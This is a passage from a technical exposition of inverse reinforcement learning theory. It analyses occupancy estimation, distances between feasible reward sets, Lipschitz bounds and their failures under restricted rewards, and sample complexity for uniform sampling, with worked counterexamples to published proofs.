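samples, where S is again the number of states. With ten states and the same π_min and δ, this is about 745. As π_min approaches zero the bound grows without limit, so no finite sample is enough for every expert who mixes.

The assumption that π_min = 0.01 is hard to justify from data, so the constant has to come from knowledge about the expert. If the expert plays some action in a state with probability 0.0001, the assumption is false, but 688 draws in that state will probably not include the action, and the error will go unnoticed.

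### Filling in unseen pairs

Some authors replace the zeros with small positive numbers. Çelikok and colleagues set d̂(s, a) to the observed frequency if the pair occurs in the data and to 1/(SA) otherwise, where A is the number of actions. They then divide to get the policy. The observed frequencies already sum to one, so the filled estimate sums to more than one whenever a pair is missing. For example, if ten of 50 pairs are missing, the sum is 1.2.

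More data doesn't fix this. Suppose there are ten states and five actions, and the expert plays one action in each state. However long the record, 40 of the 50 state-action pairs never occur, and each receives an estimated occupancy of 0.02. The estimated occupancies therefore sum to at least 1.8, and their total error is always at least 0.8. In a state with true occupancy 0.01, the estimated policy plays the expert's action with probability 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11, and each of the four other actions with probability 0.22. The estimated policy therefore doesn't converge to the true one under this rule, although the paper describes that convergence as clear.

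The size of the added numbers hardly affects the feasible set, because any positive probability marks an action as played. Every action in every state is then in the estimated support, so every advantage must be zero. The only ordinary rewards left in the estimated set are those that make all actions optimal, whatever the expert did. For the commuter who always takes the bridge, the set contains only rewards that make the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry equally good.

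Metelli and colleagues fill in fewer values, using the uniform policy 1/A only in states without data and the uniform next-state distribution 1/S only for state-action pairs the learner has never sampled. Their estimates sum to one and keep the zero probabilities in visited states. But in an unvisited state, the uniform policy forces all actions to be equally good, although nothing in the data justifies constraining the reward there. This does no harm in their setting, because their learner samples every pair in its first round and so never needs the rule. With a fixed dataset, it is safer to treat every action in an unvisited state as unplayed. Like the occupancy form, this leaves the reward there free apart from its effect on other states.

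Positive estimates for unseen events are useful for predicting the expert's next action when the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the action taken. That penalty is infinite if the expert takes an action that was assigned zero probability. Canonne points out that plain frequencies can't guarantee a finite expected penalty with any finite sample, while estimators that add a constant to each count can. But an estimate made for prediction shouldn't determine the support for a feasible set.

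### Frequencies that no policy could produce

Even without any filling, the estimated occupancy may be impossible. The occupancy measure of a policy satisfies one flow constraint for each state s, the balance of discounted time used earlier in the duality argument:

Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The left side sums over actions and the right side over all pairs (s′, a′), and μ₀ is the distribution of the starting state. Together with d ≥ 0, these constraints define the polytope of attainable occupancy measures.

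In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the constraint for s0 is d(go) + d(stay) = 0.1 + 0.9 d(stay). The expert never stays, so d(go) = 0.1. If two of ten draws are "go", the estimate is (0.2, 0, 0.8) for go, stay and s1, and no policy has this occupancy measure. Ten draws contain exactly one "go" with probability 0.39, so the estimate violates the constraints with probability 0.61. With 15 draws, the estimate always violates them, because no count out of 15 gives a frequency of 0.1.

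This matters when the estimate is used to compare returns. Under a reward of 1 for "go" and 0 for everything else, the best attainable ⟨d, r⟩ is 0.1, but the estimate gives 0.2. The expert would appear to earn more than the optimum, and the formula for the expert's exploitability would return −0.1.

One remedy is to keep only the estimated policy π̂ and compute the occupancy measure that it really produces. Call this measure d′. In the two-state example, π̂ always chooses "go", so d′ is exactly right. In general, d′ can differ from the expert's occupancy d by more than d̂ does, but only up to a limit. Write ‖x‖ for the sum of the absolute entries of x, so that the total error is ‖d̂ − d‖, and let d(s) and d′(s) be the occupancies of states. Then

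d′(s, a) − d(s, a) = [d′(s) − d(s)] π̂(a | s) + d(s) [π̂(a | s) − π(a | s)]

Take absolute values and sum over all pairs. The part with d′(s) − d(s) contributes at most γ‖d′ − d‖, because both measures satisfy the flow constraints with the same starting distribution, and the transition model can't increase a total difference. Moving this contribution to the left gives

(1 − γ)‖d′ − d‖ ≤ Σ d(s) |π̂(a | s) − π(a | s)|, summed over s and a.

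For the right side, use d̂(s)π̂(a | s) = d̂(s, a) to write

d(s) [π̂(a | s) − π(a | s)] = [d(s) − d̂(s)] π̂(a | s) + [d̂(s, a) − d(s, a)]

Each bracket contributes at most ‖d̂ − d‖ to the sum, so

‖d′ − d‖ ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) ‖d̂ − d‖

If the transition model is also estimated, the limit increases by γ/(1 − γ) times the average total error of p̂, weighted by the expert's occupancies.

The factor 2/(1 − γ) greatly increases the number of draws needed. With γ = 0.9 it equals 20, so to guarantee that d′ is within 0.05 of the truth, the total error must be at most 0.0025. For 50 pairs and δ = 0.05, Weissman's bound then requires about 12 million draws. With γ = 0.99 and a total error of 0.05, the bound on the error in d′ is 10, which is useless because two distributions can never differ by more than 2.

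A tighter proof would not remove the growth with 1/(1 − γ). Let γ = 0.99, and let an expert in s0 stay with probability 0.99 and leave for the absorbing state s1 with probability 0.01. Its occupancies are 99/199 for "stay", 1/199 for "leave" and 99/199 for s1. Suppose 199 draws contain 100 of "stay", none of "leave" and 99 of s1. The total error in the sample frequencies is 2/199, about 0.01. But the estimated policy never leaves, so d′ puts all its weight on "stay" and differs from d by 200/199. This is exactly 100 times the error in the frequencies, and 100 is 1/(1 − γ).

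Here nearly half of the draws were in s1, which an agent that starts in s0 can reach only by leaving. The occupancy estimate contains this evidence, but the policy estimate does not use it. An observer who knows the transition model can use it by replacing d̂ with the nearest point of the polytope, which a linear programme can find. The expert's occupancy measure d is in the polytope, so the nearest point is at most ‖d̂ − d‖ from d̂ and, by the triangle inequality, at most 2‖d̂ − d‖ from d. This bound no longer has the factor 1/(1 − γ). In the example, every point of the polytope within ‖d̂ − d‖ of d̂ gives "leave" a positive occupancy, so the correction also restores an action missing from the record.

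## How to measure the distance between two sets of rewards

Once an observer has estimated the expert's policy and the transition model, the formula for the feasible set turns them into an estimated set R̂. To say how wrong R̂ is, we need a distance between R̂ and the true set R. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance, which starts from a distance d(r, r̂) between single rewards:

D(R, R̂) = max { sup_r inf_r̂ d(r, r̂), sup_r̂ inf_r d(r, r̂) }

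Here r ranges over R and r̂ over R̂, and "inf" and "sup" are the smallest and largest values, or their limits. The first term in the braces is the distance from R̂ to the true reward it approximates worst. Keeping this term small requires R̂ to contain a reward close to every true one, and Lindner and colleagues compare a requirement of this kind to recall. Keeping the other term small requires every reward in R̂ to be close to a true one, which they compare to precision.

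A useless estimate can satisfy either requirement alone. The set of all rewards has zero recall error because it contains R. The set containing only the zero reward has zero precision error because the zero reward is feasible for every expert. In the two-action example, where R is the diagonal of a square, let d be the largest difference between two rewards in any entry. The square contains (1, −1), which is 1 away from the diagonal, and the diagonal contains (1, 1), which is 1 away from (0, 0). Both estimates are therefore at a Hausdorff distance of 1 from R. An observer who never sees the expert take action 2 estimates a triangle that contains the diagonal, so this estimate has only precision error.

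With this d and rewards between −1 and 1, the Hausdorff distance never exceeds 1, because the zero reward belongs to both sets and is at most 1 from any other reward. Metelli and colleagues' 2023 definition allows any ε below 2, but a guarantee with ε of 1 or more holds automatically.

### Three distances between single rewards

The 2023 paper considers three choices of d for problems with H steps:

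- The largest difference in reward, over all states, actions and steps.
- The largest difference in optimal Q-values, where each Q-value is the most an agent can earn after a given action.
- The planning loss, which is how much an agent loses under r by following a policy that is optimal under r̂. If several policies are optimal under r̂, the worst one counts.

The largest difference in reward controls the other two. Suppose no entry differs by more than ε. Any fixed policy then earns totals under r and r̂ that differ by at most Hε, so the optimal Q-values also differ by at most Hε. For the planning loss, let π be optimal under r and π̂ under r̂, and write V(π; r) for the value of π under r. Then

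V(π; r) − V(π̂; r) = [V(π; r) − V(π; r̂)] + [V(π; r̂) − V(π̂; r̂)] + [V(π̂; r̂) − V(π̂; r)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is optimal under r̂. The other two are each at most Hε, so the loss is at most 2Hε. These inequalities hold for every pair of rewards, so they also hold for the Hausdorff distances.

The constants H, for the error in optimal Q-values, and 2H, for the planning loss, cannot be improved. Both are reached in a problem with one state, ten steps and two actions, where the true rewards are 0.05 and −0.05 at every step and the estimated reward is zero. The rewards differ by 0.05, and the optimal Q-values differ by up to 0.5, which is H times as much. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, including the one that always takes the worse action and earns −0.5 instead of 0.5. That policy's planning loss is 1, or 2H times 0.05. To guarantee a planning loss of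 at most 0.1 over ten steps using this bound, an observer has to estimate rewards to within 0.005.

Metelli and colleagues also show that if the optimal Q-values for two rewards differ by at most ε, the planning loss is at most 2Hε. The rewards themselves then differ by at most 2ε, because each reward equals its optimal Q-value minus the expected optimal value of the next state, and both terms differ by at most ε. A small planning loss does not limit the difference between rewards in this way. For example, r and r/100 have the same optimal policies, so the planning loss between them is zero however far apart their entries are.

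### A weakness of planning loss

A Hausdorff distance based on planning loss is a weak test of the estimate, although planning loss seems the most practical of the three. If the true reward is zero, every policy has zero planning loss. The zero reward is always in R, so every reward in R̂ has zero planning loss against some reward in R, and the precision error is zero for any estimate. Even the set of all rewards, used as the estimate, therefore meets both requirements.

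Recall is almost as easy to satisfy. The reward that gives 0 to the actions in the expert's record and −1 to all others belongs to R̂ whatever the estimated transition model. Its optimal policies use only actions the expert has played, and such policies are optimal under every reward in R. So one observation of the expert in each state at each step, with no transition samples, brings this Hausdorff distance to zero. Metelli and colleagues left the minimum sample size for this version of the problem to future work.

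Copying the expert causes no planning loss while the environment stays the same, so planning loss can test a reward only in a changed environment. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues evaluated rewards in a second, target environment, but they assumed that every reward feasible in the source environment also makes the expert's target policy optimal. The reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others is feasible in the source, so under this assumption the expert can use only actions in the target that it already plays in the same states of the source. An observer could therefore copy those actions. Copying does fail in the paper's experiments, but they use rewards that depend only on the state, which generally excludes the 0/−1 reward.

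### One reference reward in each set

The 2021 guarantee also covers less than a Hausdorff distance would. It fixes one reference reward in R, such as the expert's own, and one in R̂, such as the reward that a selection rule picks. The estimate is accurate if each set contains a reward whose optimal Q-values are within ε of those of the other set's reference. Metelli and colleagues require this of both sets because, if only R̂ had to meet the condition, the set of all rewards would count as an accurate estimate.

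The references can be any two rewards, but the guarantee holds for only one pair at a time. If each of a thousand pairs has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that they all pass can be much lower. A Hausdorff guarantee requires all rewards to pass simultaneously, so it implies the guarantee for any single pair.

This extra coverage requires more data. For a fixed function V with values between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 2,952 samples from a state-action pair are enough to estimate the average of V over next states to within 0.05 with probability 0.95, however many next states are possible. But the worst V for a given sample is 1 wherever p̂ is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, so the error equals the total error of p̂. For the same guarantee to hold for every V at once, Weissman's bound requires 7,942 samples for ten next states and 57,849 for a hundred.

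Hoeffding's inequality works here only if V is fixed before sampling. This holds for the expert's own reward but not for a reward picked from R̂, because R̂ depends on the sample. The 2021 paper nevertheless uses the inequality for both.

Lindner and colleagues' 2022 criterion is harder to classify. Its definition refers to each reward in both sets, but in 2023 Metelli and colleagues grouped it with the criteria that use a reference pair. Zhao and colleagues point out that its proof does not cover every V at once, and that fixing this multiplies the leading term of the sample size by S, the number of states.

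### Comparing rewards built from the same parts

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, based on their reward mapping from pairs (V, ζ) to rewards. For each pair, they compute one reward, r, from the true policy and transition model and another, r̂, from the estimates. The distance between the true and estimated mappings is the largest d(r, r̂) over all permitted pairs.

Whatever d is, the Hausdorff distance between the sets that the true and estimated mappings produce is at most the largest distance between the rewards they produce from the same V and ζ. Every r in the true set comes from some V and ζ, and the estimated mapping turns the same V and ζ into a reward r̂ in the estimated set. The reward in the estimated set nearest to r therefore can't be farther from r than r̂ is. The same argument works with the two sets swapped. The result covers the full sets the mappings produce,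 which can include rewards as large as 3H, so it doesn't apply directly to sets restricted to [−1, 1].

The mapping distance can also be positive when the feasible sets are identical. Suppose each state has only one action, and state s leads to x in the true model and to y in the estimated one. The expert has no choice, so it is optimal under every reward, and both feasible sets contain all rewards. But if V is 0 in s, 1 in x and −1 in y, the formula gives s a reward of −1 in the true model and 1 in the estimated one. If d is the largest difference in reward, the mapping distance is therefore at least 2.

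The largest difference in reward is too strict a choice of d for learners who can't choose which states to sample, because some states may be almost impossible to reach. Zhao and colleagues instead choose a policy, compute how much its value differs between the two rewards at each state, and average over the states it visits. A small average doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent planning with the estimate will do well. In the two-action example, suppose the true reward is (1, −1), the estimate is (0.9, 1), and the chosen policy always plays action 1. The policy's value differs by only 0.1, but an agent planning with the estimate would choose action 2, which earns 2 less than action 1 under the true reward.

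Zhao and colleagues therefore also require that the estimate never exceed the true reward. Let π be optimal under r and let its value under r̂ be within ε of its value under r. If π̂ is optimal under r̂, then

V(π̂; r) ≥ V(π̂; r̂) ≥ V(π; r̂) ≥ V(π; r) − ε

The planning loss is at most ε, without a further factor of H.

Zhao and colleagues also give a counterexample to Lindner and colleagues' criterion, which measures planning loss from the starting state but computes the policy for r̂ in the estimated environment. They prove that the measured error is zero whenever the estimated policy is correct, even if the transition model is completely wrong. This is because planning with a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others always reproduces the expert's choices.

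In the example, every action leads to state 1 in the true model and to state 2 in the estimated one, and the expert always plays action 1. Let the problem have two steps and start in state 1, with V equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and no penalties. In state 1, the true mapping gives rewards of 0 and then 1, while the estimated mapping gives 1 both times. In the true environment, the rewards add up to 1 under the true mapping and 2 under the estimated one, so the mappings are at least 1 apart. The published proof compares values from the second step onwards, which are equal in a two-step problem, but the difference at the first step is enough for the result.

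However, the feasible sets in this example are identical. No action affects the next state in either model, so the expert is optimal exactly when action 1 has the highest immediate reward in every state. The example shows that the two mappings differ, but not that the criterion fails to detect an error in the set.

A different example does show this. Suppose there are two steps. At the first, action 1 leads to x and action 2 leads to y, but the estimated model swaps them. The expert plays action 1, and x and y each have only one action. Consider a reward of −1 for action 1, 1 for action 2, 1 in x and −1 in y. In the true model both actions earn a total of 0, so the reward is feasible. In the estimated model, action 1 earns −2 and action 2 earns 2. To close this gap, the four entries must change by a total of at least 4, so at least one must change by 1 or more. The Hausdorff distance for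 the largest difference in reward is therefore 1, its maximum, while the criterion of Lindner and colleagues is still zero.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

The largest difference in reward has the opposite fault, because it counts changes that don't affect behaviour. The rewards (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5) are 0.5 apart, although the second is half the first. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0.9, 0, 0.9) for "go", "stay" and s1 differ only by shaping but are 0.9 apart. The distance can also be small when behaviour differs, since (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) are only 0.02 apart but their optimal actions are opposite.

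This matters less for sets than for single rewards. A feasible set contains the shaped and rescaled versions of each of its members, as long as they stay within the limits on rewards, so the Hausdorff distance can match a reward with whichever version is closest. But a selection rule returns only one version, and the mapping distance fixes in advance which reward each one is compared with. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider the case where an algorithm returns a reward that fits the feedback as well as the target does but differs from it. Whether the difference is harmful depends on the application.

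*STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) proposes distances that remove shaping and scale before comparing rewards. One version replaces each reward with its advantages under a fixed policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, divides these by their overall size, and applies an ordinary distance to the results. In the two-state example, (0, 0, 1) and (0.9, 0, 0.9) both become (1, −1, 0) if "size" means the largest absolute entry, so their distance is zero. *STARC* proves that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

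These guarantees apply to one environment, because the advantages depend on the transition model. Suppose again that "stay" and "go" swap their effects, making "stay" the best choice under (0, 0, 1). Under (0.9, 0, 0.9), choosing "go" for ever is worth 9 and "stay" only 8.1. The optimal actions under the two rewards are now opposite, although their STARC distance in the original environment was zero. The 0.9 difference between the original rewards is therefore useful for predicting behaviour after such a change.

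Dividing by size also makes weak preferences look the same as strong ones. In the two-action example, (0.001, −0.001) and (1, −1) both become (1, −1), while every reward on the diagonal becomes (0, 0). The Hausdorff distance between the diagonal and the triangle is therefore still 1, however rarely the expert plays action 2.

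## Lipschitz bounds from estimation error to reward-set error

Small errors in the estimated policy and transition model do little harm if they change the feasible reward set only slightly. A Lipschitz bound limits the change in the set to a fixed multiple of the estimation error. The feasible reward set satisfies such a bound for errors in the transition model, but it jumps when the estimated support of the policy is wrong. If an observer restricts the form of the reward, the set can also jump when the transition model changes.

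### One played action or all of them

The explicit formula builds a feasible reward r from values V, penalties ζ, the expert's support and the transition model. To find a similar reward in the estimated set, keep V and, where possible, ζ, and replace the support and the transition model with their estimates. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues used this construction to prove that for every r in the true set R, the estimated set R̂ contains an r̂ with

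|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) · 1[πᴱ(a | s) = 0 and π̂(a | s) > 0] + γ |Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)|

for every state-action pair, with the sum over s′.

The transition term is the change in the shaping part of the formula. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, let V(s0) = 9 and V(s1) = 10, so that "go" has reward 0. Suppose the estimated model sends the agent to s1 with probability 0.95 and leaves it in s0 otherwise. The formula then gives "go" a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 9.95 = 0.045 instead of 0. The error is small because the two states have similar values. With the same estimated model, the error would be 0.9 if the values were at opposite ends of their range, −10 and 10.

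The policy term contributes error only when the estimated policy includes an action that the expert never plays. r̂ can't penalise that action, so the error is ζ. If the estimated policy instead omits an action that the expert plays, r̂ can set the penalty for that action to zero, and no error arises. Accurately recorded demonstrations contain only actions that the expert plays, so one observation of the expert in each state removes the policy term.

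Swapping R and R̂ gives a bound for each estimated reward. The omitted actions affect this bound because a reward in R̂ may penalise an action that the expert plays, which no reward in R can do. To remove this error, the observer has to identify every action the expert plays. Metelli and colleagues note that this is more demanding, and that the difference disappears if the expert plays one action per state, as they assume.

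With a known transition model, observing one of the expert's actions in each state therefore guarantees that R̂ contains the expert's own reward, but excluding all spurious rewards requires observing every action the expert plays. In the two-action example, if the data omit action 2, R̂ also contains the spurious reward (1, −1), which gives action 2 a penalty of 2. Keeping V = 1 and removing the penalty gives (1, 1), which differs from the spurious reward by 2 in one entry. The nearest reward on the diagonal, (0, 0), differs from it by only 1 in each entry, so the construction doesn't always find the closest match.

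On their conference slides, Metelli and colleagues shorten the policy term to a constant times the "distance" between πᴱ and π̂, which must be a distance between their supports. In their version for finite horizons, Lindner and colleagues instead multiply the penalty by |πᴱ(a | s) − π̂(a | s)|. This works if both policies are deterministic, because the difference is then 0 or 1, but it fails if the expert randomizes. With p = 0.05, it would put a diagonal reward within 0.1 of (1, −1), when every diagonal reward is at least 1 away.

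### A bound on the Hausdorff distance

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the construction can also fail because r̂ can fall outside this range. In a ten-step example from Metelli and colleagues (2023), the expert stays in a state worth 0, but the estimated model sends it to a state worth 9 from the second step onwards. To keep the first state's value at 0, the formula must give the expert's first action a reward of −9.

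Their solution is to shrink the new reward until it fits. As before, ‖pₕ − p̂ₕ‖ is the total error in the next-state probabilities, here for a given state, action and step. Let

ρ = max (H − h + 1) · ( |1[πₕᴱ(a | s) = 0] − 1[π̂ₕ(a | s) = 0]| + ‖pₕ − p̂ₕ‖ ),

with the maximum over all states, actions and steps. The theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance D, based on the largest difference in reward:

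D(R, R̂) ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

Suppose first that the estimated support is correct everywhere. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take any r in R, with its values V and penalties ζ. Put p̂ in place of p in the formula and call the result r̃. The estimated policy is optimal under r̃, but r̃ may be out of range.
2. The rewards r and r̃ differ only in the transition term, by Σ [pₕ(s′ | s, a) − p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a)] Vₕ₊₁(s′). Since |Vₕ₊₁| ≤ H − h, the difference is at most (H − h)‖pₕ − p̂ₕ‖, which is at most ρ.
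3. No entry of r̃ is therefore larger than 1 + ρ in absolute value, and r̂ = r̃/(1 + ρ) lies between −1 and 1. Without limits on the rewards, the feasible set is a cone, so dividing by a positive number keeps the reward feasible. Hence r̂ is in R̂.
4. Rearranging gives r − r̂ = [(r − r̃) + ρr] / (1 + ρ). Both terms in the numerator are at most ρ in absolute value, so no entry of r̂ is off by more than 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

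Since ρ is symmetric in the true and estimated problems, the same steps show that every reward in R̂ has a close match in R. This bounds both one-sided distances in the Hausdorff distance.

The published proof has a gap when the supports differ. The penalties are limited there to H − h + 1, half the correct limit, so the difference between r and r̃ can exceed ρ. The theorem still holds because ρ is at least 1 whenever the supports differ, which makes the bound 2ρ/(1 + ρ) at least 1, and the distance never exceeds 1 because both sets contain the zero reward.

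The bound is therefore nontrivial (below 1) only if the support is exactly right and the total transition error is below 1/(H − h + 1) for every state, action and step. In a ten-step problem with a correct support and a total error of 0.05 everywhere, ρ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.67. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 in this problem, the observer needs ρ ≤ 1/19, which means a total error of at most about 0.005 at the first step.

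The theorem is a Lipschitz bound because 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is at most 2ρ. The same proof works for discounted problems if 1/(1 − γ) replaces H − h + 1.

This distance needs the limit on rewards. Without it, the distance could only be zero or infinite, because multiplying every reward by ten would leave both cones unchanged but multiply the distance between them by ten. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) allows unbounded rewards and bounds a Hausdorff distance that uses its own measure of how far apart two rewards are.

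Any valid bound must grow with the horizon. A simplified version of an example by Metelli and colleagues has 11 steps. At the first step, the agent chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to state x or state y, and it stays in the state it reaches for the other ten steps. The expert's action leads to each state with probability 0.5. The other action leads to x with probability 0.51 and to y with probability 0.49, but the observer estimates 0.5 for both, a total error of 0.02.

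Let x give a reward of −1 per step and y a reward of 1. The other action then leads to 0.2 less future reward than the expert's, so the expert's action is optimal even if its immediate reward is 0.8 and the other action's is 1. In the estimated model, the future is the same after both actions, so the expert's action is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high as the other's. The nearest reward function that satisfies this gives both actions 0.9, a change of 0.1. The theorem's bound is 0.36, less than four times this change.

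### The jump at a missing action

The two-action example has one step and no transition error. If action 2 is missing from the record, then ρ = 1 and the bound is 1, which equals the distance between the triangle and the diagonal.

This distance doesn't depend on p. It is still 1 if the expert plays action 2 one time in a million, and the observer is then far more likely to miss that action. Estimating the probabilities more accurately doesn't help, because any action an optimal expert plays, however rarely, must be optimal.

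The jump occurs for any horizon. Metelli and colleagues place the choice in a state where every action leads to the same next state, so later rewards can't compensate for the difference between the two actions, and the distance is still 1.

If the actions lead to different states, later rewards may compensate for part of the difference, but the distance is still at least 1/H. Suppose the record covers every state and step, and give a reward of 1 to every action it contains and −1 to all others. This reward is in R̂ whatever the estimated transition model, because the estimated policy earns the maximum at every step. Consider the last step at which the record omits an action that the expert plays. The omitted action earns 2 less than a recorded one, and the expert earns 1 per step after either. A reward in R has to make the two actions equally good. If no entry of the reward changes by more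 than x, the difference between the two actions' totals changes by at most 2x per step, or 2xH over all steps, so closing the gap of 2 requires x to be at least 1/H.

The theorem gives a Lipschitz bound only because ρ counts any error in the support as at least 1. If we instead measure policy error by the difference in action probabilities, the feasible set is discontinuous in the policy, so an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the set by a fixed amount.

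### Restrictions that break continuity

Many methods consider only some of the feasible rewards, such as those that depend only on the state. The proof may then fail even when the support is correct, because r̂ can depend on the action when r doesn't. A similar obstacle arises in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), where additional experts restrict the penalties. Its error lemma replaces the penalties with the nearest ones that the estimated restrictions allow. For some restrictions, however, no nearby reward exists, and in 2023 Metelli and colleagues gave counterexamples for three of them.

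**State-only rewards.** Suppose there are two steps. From s0, the expert's action leads to x with probability 0.51 and to y otherwise, while the other action leads to each with probability 0.5. In x and y the agent has no choice. Both actions earn the same reward in s0, so the expert is optimal exactly when

0.51 r(x) + 0.49 r(y) ≥ 0.5 r(x) + 0.5 r(y),

which reduces to r(x) ≥ r(y). If the observer estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51, the condition becomes r(y) ≥ r(x). The reward with r(x) = 1 and r(y) = −1 is in the true set, and the nearest one in the estimated set has r(x) = r(y) = 0. The distance is therefore 1. It would also be 1 if the probabilities were 0.5001 and 0.4999.

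If rewards can depend on the action, a much smaller change is enough. In the estimated model, the expected future reward of the expert's action is 0.02 lower than that of the other action. Raising the immediate reward of the expert's action by 0.01 and lowering the other's by 0.01 offsets this difference.

The jump occurs because the two actions have almost the same effect. If the expert's action led to x with probability 0.7, an estimate of 0.6 would leave the set unchanged. But if both actions led to x with probability exactly 0.5, every state-only reward would be feasible. The estimated probabilities would hardly ever be equal, so the estimated set would nearly always exclude half of these rewards, and the distance would then be 1 however large the sample.

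**Rewards constant over time.** Over two steps, an expert may play different actions in the same state. Suppose it plays action 2 in s0 at the first step and, if it is still in s0, action 1 at the second. Action 1 keeps the agent in s0 with probability 0.5, and action 2 does so with probability 0.51. Otherwise the agent moves to s1, where it has no choice of action and earns c. In s0, action 1 earns r₁ and action 2 earns r₂ at both steps.

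The second step requires r₁ ≥ r₂. The first requires

r₂ + 0.51 r₁ + 0.49 c ≥ r₁ + 0.5 r₁ + 0.5 c,

or r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.01 (r₁ − c). The left side can't be negative, so r₁ ≥ c. The expert gives up some reward at first for a better chance of staying in s0, which makes sense only if s0 is the better place to be. If the observer estimates 0.49 for action 2, the same steps give c ≥ r₁.

Metelli and colleagues consider a true reward with r₁ = 1 and c = 0.5. In the nearest estimated reward, r₁ and c are both 0.75, so the distance between the sets is at least 1/4. With r₁ = r₂ = 1 and c = −1, all three values are 0 in the nearest estimated reward, which raises the distance to 1. The main text lists the expert's two actions in the wrong order and gives r₂ a value slightly too low to be feasible, but both are correct in the appendix's derivation.

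This problem doesn't arise in discounted settings where the expert's policy never changes, because the explicit formula already produces constant rewards, so requiring them excludes nothing.

Some methods impose a minimum action gap, requiring every unplayed action to be worse than the expert's by at least β > 0, which rules out the zero reward. In the 11-step problem, suppose the expert's action now leads to x with probability 0.51 and the other action with probability 0.5. The immediate rewards can differ by at most 2. If the reward is 1 per step in x and −1 in y, later rewards add 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2, so the largest possible gap is 2.2. If the observer requires a gap of 2.1 at the first step, the true set contains rewards that achieve it. But if the observer estimates 0.5 for the expert's action, later rewards add nothing to the gap, so the largest possible gap is 2 and the estimated set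 is empty.

The published example needs two changes to work. Its estimated probability is as far below 1/2 as the true probability is above 1/2, so swapping the rewards of x and y produces the same gap as before. Its definition also allows actions the expert doesn't play to tie with those the expert does, so every set contains the zero reward and none can be empty.

The example also depends on the required gap being above 2, the largest gap that immediate rewards alone can create. Smaller required gaps don't break continuity. If the required gap is 1 and the estimated support is correct, the reward r̃ from the proof above has the same penalties as r, so its gaps are large enough, but dividing it by 1 + ρ could make them too small. We can instead take a weighted average of r̃ and a reward g that gives 0.5 to played actions and −0.5 to unplayed ones, with weight 1/(1 + 2ρ) on r̃ and 2ρ/(1 +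 2ρ) on g. Under g, every unplayed action is worse by exactly 1 whatever the transition model, so the average also has the required gap. The average lies between −1 and 1 and differs from r by at most 4ρ/(1 + 2ρ), which is again a Lipschitz bound.

### Consequences for methods that restrict the reward

Metelli and colleagues argue that where continuity fails, an observer can't efficiently recover the restricted set by estimating the transition model. The example supports this for state-only rewards. For any sample size, there is an environment where two actions have effects that differ by less than the estimation error, so no single sample size works for all environments. Metelli and colleagues add that this limitation comes from estimating the set this way, and that state-only rewards may still be learnable by other means.

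Restricting rewards to depend only on the state is attractive because it generally excludes the uninformative reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. But it also removes the freedom to adjust rewards for individual actions, which is what makes it possible to compensate for small errors in the transition model.

The jump can affect a method that returns only one reward. In the state-only example, suppose a rule picks the reward with the largest action gap. It assigns 1 to x and −1 to y under the true model, and the reverse under the estimated model. In the original environment, an agent that plans with the reversed reward takes the wrong action but loses only 0.02. In a new environment where one action always leads to x and another always leads to y, the agent would choose y and lose 2. The error therefore does the most harm when the observer transfers the reward.

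In their 2021 experiments, Metelli and colleagues combine state-only rewards with a rule of this kind and get good results. In one experiment, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the centre that pushes it back with some probability. The learner observes an expert where this probability is 0.8 and uses the recovered reward where it is 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The reward leads to an optimal policy in all four cases, while a copy of the expert's policy does worse the more the environments differ. In another, on 200 randomly generated environments, even a rule that picks a feasible reward at random improves with more data, though more slowly than the other rules. These results are consistent with the counterexamples because they measure how selected rewards perform in particular environments, while the theorem must hold even for the worst reward in the worst environment.

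Suppose the support is correct and the observer relaxes the restriction, accepting estimated rewards whose entries are within ρ/(1 + ρ) of a state-only reward. If r is state-only, so is r/(1 + ρ), and the entries of the reward r̂ from the proof are within ρ/(1 + ρ) of it. The relaxed set therefore contains a close match for every reward in the true set. But it still contains rewards that rank x and y in the wrong order, and these can be as far from the true set as before.

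## How many samples are needed when the learner can query the environment and the expert

The Lipschitz bound gives error levels for the support and the transition model that are small enough to keep the estimated set within a target distance of the true set. To reduce these errors, the learner queries a generative model by choosing a state, an action and a step. Each query returns a next state and the expert's action in the chosen state, and counts as one sample.

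### Uniform sampling and its stopping rule

The simplest plan is to query everything equally often. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues analysed a learner of this kind, US-IRL, starting with the case where it already knows the expert's policy. In each round it takes one sample from every combination of state, action and step, or SAH samples in all. After n rounds it computes, for each step h,

Cₕ = 2(H − h + 1) √(2β/n), where β = ln(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) ln(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

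It stops once the largest of these numbers is at most ε.

The rule follows from a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the divergence between the estimated and true next-state distributions stays below β/n for every combination in every round. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total error to √(2β/n), and substituting this into the Lipschitz bound 2ρ gives Cₕ. The paper's algorithm listing has an extra factor of 2 under the root, which would roughly double the sample size, but the proof uses the rule given here.

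The term with S − 1 comes from estimating a whole set of rewards. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst reward, so the learner has to control the total error across all S next states.

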